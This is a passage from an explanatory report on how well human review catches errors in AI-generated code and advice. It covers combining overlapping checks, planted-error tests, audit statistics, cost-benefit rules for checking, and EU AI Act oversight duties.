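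Thin review extends beyond one company. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), AI pull requests had a lower review rate than others, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, so people may be giving less attention to all code, not just AI code.

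He et al. recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. Otherwise, the backlog determines which changes go unreviewed.

### How two checks combine

Suppose an assistant gives a company 1,000 recommendations, and 100 of them are wrong. A check against authoritative sources finds 60 of the errors and leaves 40. A domain expert then reviews the remaining recommendations. This expert would also have found 60 of the 100 errors without the first check.

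If the two checks are independent, the expert finds 60% of the 40 errors that the source check missed, which is 24, and misses 16. But errors that survive a source check are often harder for anyone to find. If the expert finds only a quarter of them, which is 10, then 30 get through. With the same source check and the same expert, the combined detection rate is 84% in the first case and 70% in the second.

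False alarms add up as well. Suppose each check also wrongly rejects 5% of the correct recommendations it sees, and the company discards anything that either check rejects:

| Review | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct recommendations rejected | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Source check only | 40 | 45 | 4.5% |
| Both, independent | 16 | 88 | 1.9% |
| Both, overlapping | 30 | 88 | 3.6% |

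When the checks overlap, adding the expert's review nearly doubles the number of good recommendations lost and removes only ten more errors, because the source check had already caught 50 of the 60 errors this expert can find. The error correlation between the two checks is 0.58, somewhat above the 0.47 that Liu measured between models from different companies, so an overlap this large is plausible.

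Because the source check comes first and cuts the share of errors from 10% to 4.5%, the expert may also become less alert through the low-prevalence effect. Telling the expert that the advice has "already passed a source check" would probably make this worse.

A company gets more from a second check that looks for a different kind of problem. A second person who looks up the same package names will mostly find the same made-up ones. An expert who ignores the names and checks only the advice's assumptions about the company's systems could find the federal requirement in the password example.

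*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar choice for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. AI flags suspicious cases for human reviewers, but it cannot detect some types of error. Raising its detection rate for the other types from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that met their error target from 17 to 21. Adding ordinary human review of unflagged cases increased the number to 25, even with the detection rate at 60%. These results come from modelled assumptions, not real offices, but they illustrate why adding a mediocre check of a different kind can help more than perfecting the existing one.

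### Measuring detection with planted errors

These calculations require a detection rate, and a company can't get one by counting the errors its reviewers find, because it doesn't know how many they missed. One way to estimate the rate is to plant errors. Someone takes recommendations known to be correct, introduces one error into each, and mixes them at random into ordinary work without telling the reviewers which ones were changed. The organiser keeps a list of the planted errors and removes any that pass review before anyone acts on them.

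If reviewers find 45 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 90%, but a good part of that could be luck. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. If the true rate were 78%, reviewers would find 45 or more errors only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 97%, they would find 45 or fewer about as rarely.

If reviewers found 450 of 500 planted errors, the interval would narrow to roughly 87% to 92%, but few teams can plant that many. Breaking the results down by person widens the interval. For a reviewer who finds nine out of ten, it runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Fifty planted errors are enough to spot a process that is failing badly, but far too few to rank five reviewers.

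#### Planted errors may be too easy

When testing reviewers, the kinds of errors included can matter more than the number. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants caught 82% of the figures with a typo, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Only 21% of participants correctly judged one accurate figure that needed specialist knowledge to confirm.

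Suppose a company plants 40 errors like misspellings and 10 that require understanding to catch. With reviewers like these, the measured detection rate would be about 72%. If the assistant's real mistakes come in the opposite proportions, the true rate is about 41%.

People who plant errors to test reviewers are likely to use too many swapped digits and too few subtle misunderstandings, because swapping a digit takes seconds and inventing a misunderstanding takes expertise. They also can't plant mistakes they don't recognize as mistakes. A number changed by hand may contradict the next sentence, whereas a model that wrongly gives a figure of 10,000 iterations writes the whole paragraph to match. The best planted errors are based on real ones that got through review and were discovered later.

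Planting errors can also make the measured detection rate too high. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the company plants 50 more, the share of errors rises from 2% to nearly 7%. The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more errors when errors are rare, should then be weaker than in normal work. Reviewers who suspect a test may also be more careful.

This distortion can help keep people alert. The one remedy that worked for Wolfe and colleagues was a burst of frequent targets with feedback, which is roughly what planted errors provide. Leigh Coney, the consultant quoted by American Banker, recommends planting errors occasionally and sharing the results anonymously with the team. This will probably cause more false alarms, so the company should also include some difficult but correct recommendations and measure how often reviewers flag them.

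Even an imperfect test can show that reviewers miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and did about as well with omissions as with false statements. The paper also examines AI judges of clinical notes, which were much worse at catching omissions than false statements. Five kinds of remedy, including rewording the prompt and letting the judge vote several times, did not make the AI judges usable for catching omissions.

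### Auditing what reviewers accepted

An audit measures real errors instead. The company has someone recheck a random sample of approved recommendations far more thoroughly, without knowing the first reviewer's reasons. The share found wrong is a direct estimate of the error rate among approved recommendations.

An audit that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the likely error rate. If a share *p* of accepted recommendations is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. By this result, known as the rule of three, one can be 95% confident after *n* checks without an error that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. The limit is about 10% after 30 such checks and about 1% after 300, which still allows for 100 wrong recommendations among 10,000.

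The rule assumes that auditors catch every error in the sample. If they catch only 60%, the upper limit on the error rate after 300 clean checks rises from 1% to about 1.7%. If they rely on the assistant that wrote the advice, they may catch hardly any, which would make the calculation meaningless.

An audit can also estimate the detection rate for real errors. Suppose reviewers correctly reject 60 wrong recommendations and accept 900 recommendations. Auditors check 300 of the accepted ones and find six errors, or 2%. That suggests about 18 errors among all 900, so the reviewers caught about 60 of 78, or 77%. The exact interval for six errors in 300 runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the detection rate could be from about 61% to 90%. If reviewers caught 90% of planted errors but an estimated 77% of real ones, the planted errors were perhaps too easy.

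Teams can estimate the total number of errors with a method ecologists use to count animals, but the estimate is too low when reviewers tend to catch the same errors. Two reviewers check the same material separately, and the team multiplies their totals and divides by the number of errors both found. If each finds 60 errors and they share 36, the estimate is 60 × 60 / 36 = 100 errors in all. This works when the reviewers are independent. With the overlapping checks described earlier, the two would share 50 errors and the estimate would be only 72. They would have found 70 between them, so the team would conclude that two errors were left when there were 30. Close agreement between reviewers is falsely reassuring here for the same reason as with a panel of models.

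An audit of 300 thorough checks takes 100 hours at 20 minutes each, so a company may prefer to sample more heavily where mistakes would do the most damage and then weight the results to get an overall rate.

### Deciding what deserves a thorough check

No company can check everything thoroughly, and the value of a check depends on what it prevents. As a rough rule, a check is worth doing when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

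where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the detection rate, *L* the average loss if a wrong recommendation gets through, and *c* the cost of the check, including the trouble that false alarms cause.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through a case in which a reviewer checks a short brief on three companies' finances. Looking up one line takes three minutes, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking every line takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average when the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. By the formula above, the threshold would rise to 7.5% if the check caught only 60% of errors. An AI reviewer given these figures and the true error rate checked more as errors became more common, but it did not follow the break-even rule, and people might not follow it either.

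The larger the potential loss, the lower the chance of error needed to justify a check. Suppose companies that use a wrong iteration count for password hashing lose an average of 1,000 hours, with most losing nothing and a few losing all their users' passwords. A ten-minute lookup that reliably finds the error is then worth doing if the chance of an error is above one in 6,000. Neither an assistant nor a person's memory should be trusted to be that reliable, so the count is worth looking up.

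Whether a mistake can be undone matters as much as its size. If a charting library turns out to be a poor choice, a developer can replace it next week. Raising the iteration count later protects new hashes, but it does nothing for the ones a thief has already copied. Mistakes that stay hidden are also harder to undo in practice, since nobody starts repairing them. A company might sort its checks like this:

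| | Easy to notice and undo | Hard to notice or undo |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | Try it, and audit a sample later | Check the main claims against sources |
| Serious harm | Check sources, then test on a small part of the system with a way back | Check sources, and have an expert write down an answer before reading the AI's |

A company can free up most of the time it needs for the bottom right box by saving time on the top left one. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person "in the loop" approves every decision, one "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall performance. Being over the loop suits advice that is easy to reverse, as long as someone does the audits.

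Some tasks are better done without AI. Hall gave American Banker the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. In a case like that, preparing the documents without the agent may be cheaper.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of this into a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the companies that provide such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, to a degree that fits the risk, the system's autonomy and the way people use it. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

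- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, especially when the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has done;
- stop it safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

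Most technical advice falls outside these rules. The high-risk category covers listed uses, such as choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness or controlling the safety of an electricity supply, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A developer who asks a chatbot about password hashing is generally not using a high-risk system.

The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on July 27, 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

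Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so a company could comply with its wording even if its reviewers rarely caught errors. Asking reviewers to be aware of automation bias is a weak requirement, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed flawed advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people judged criminal defendants' files before trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions.

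*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for explicit tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to exercise independent judgment. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers escalate cases and whether they could change the outcome. A company could add planted errors and audits long before 2027, which would give it figures rather than an organisation chart to show a regulator.

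Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The second check adds less if both people see the same blurred photograph and the same high confidence score.
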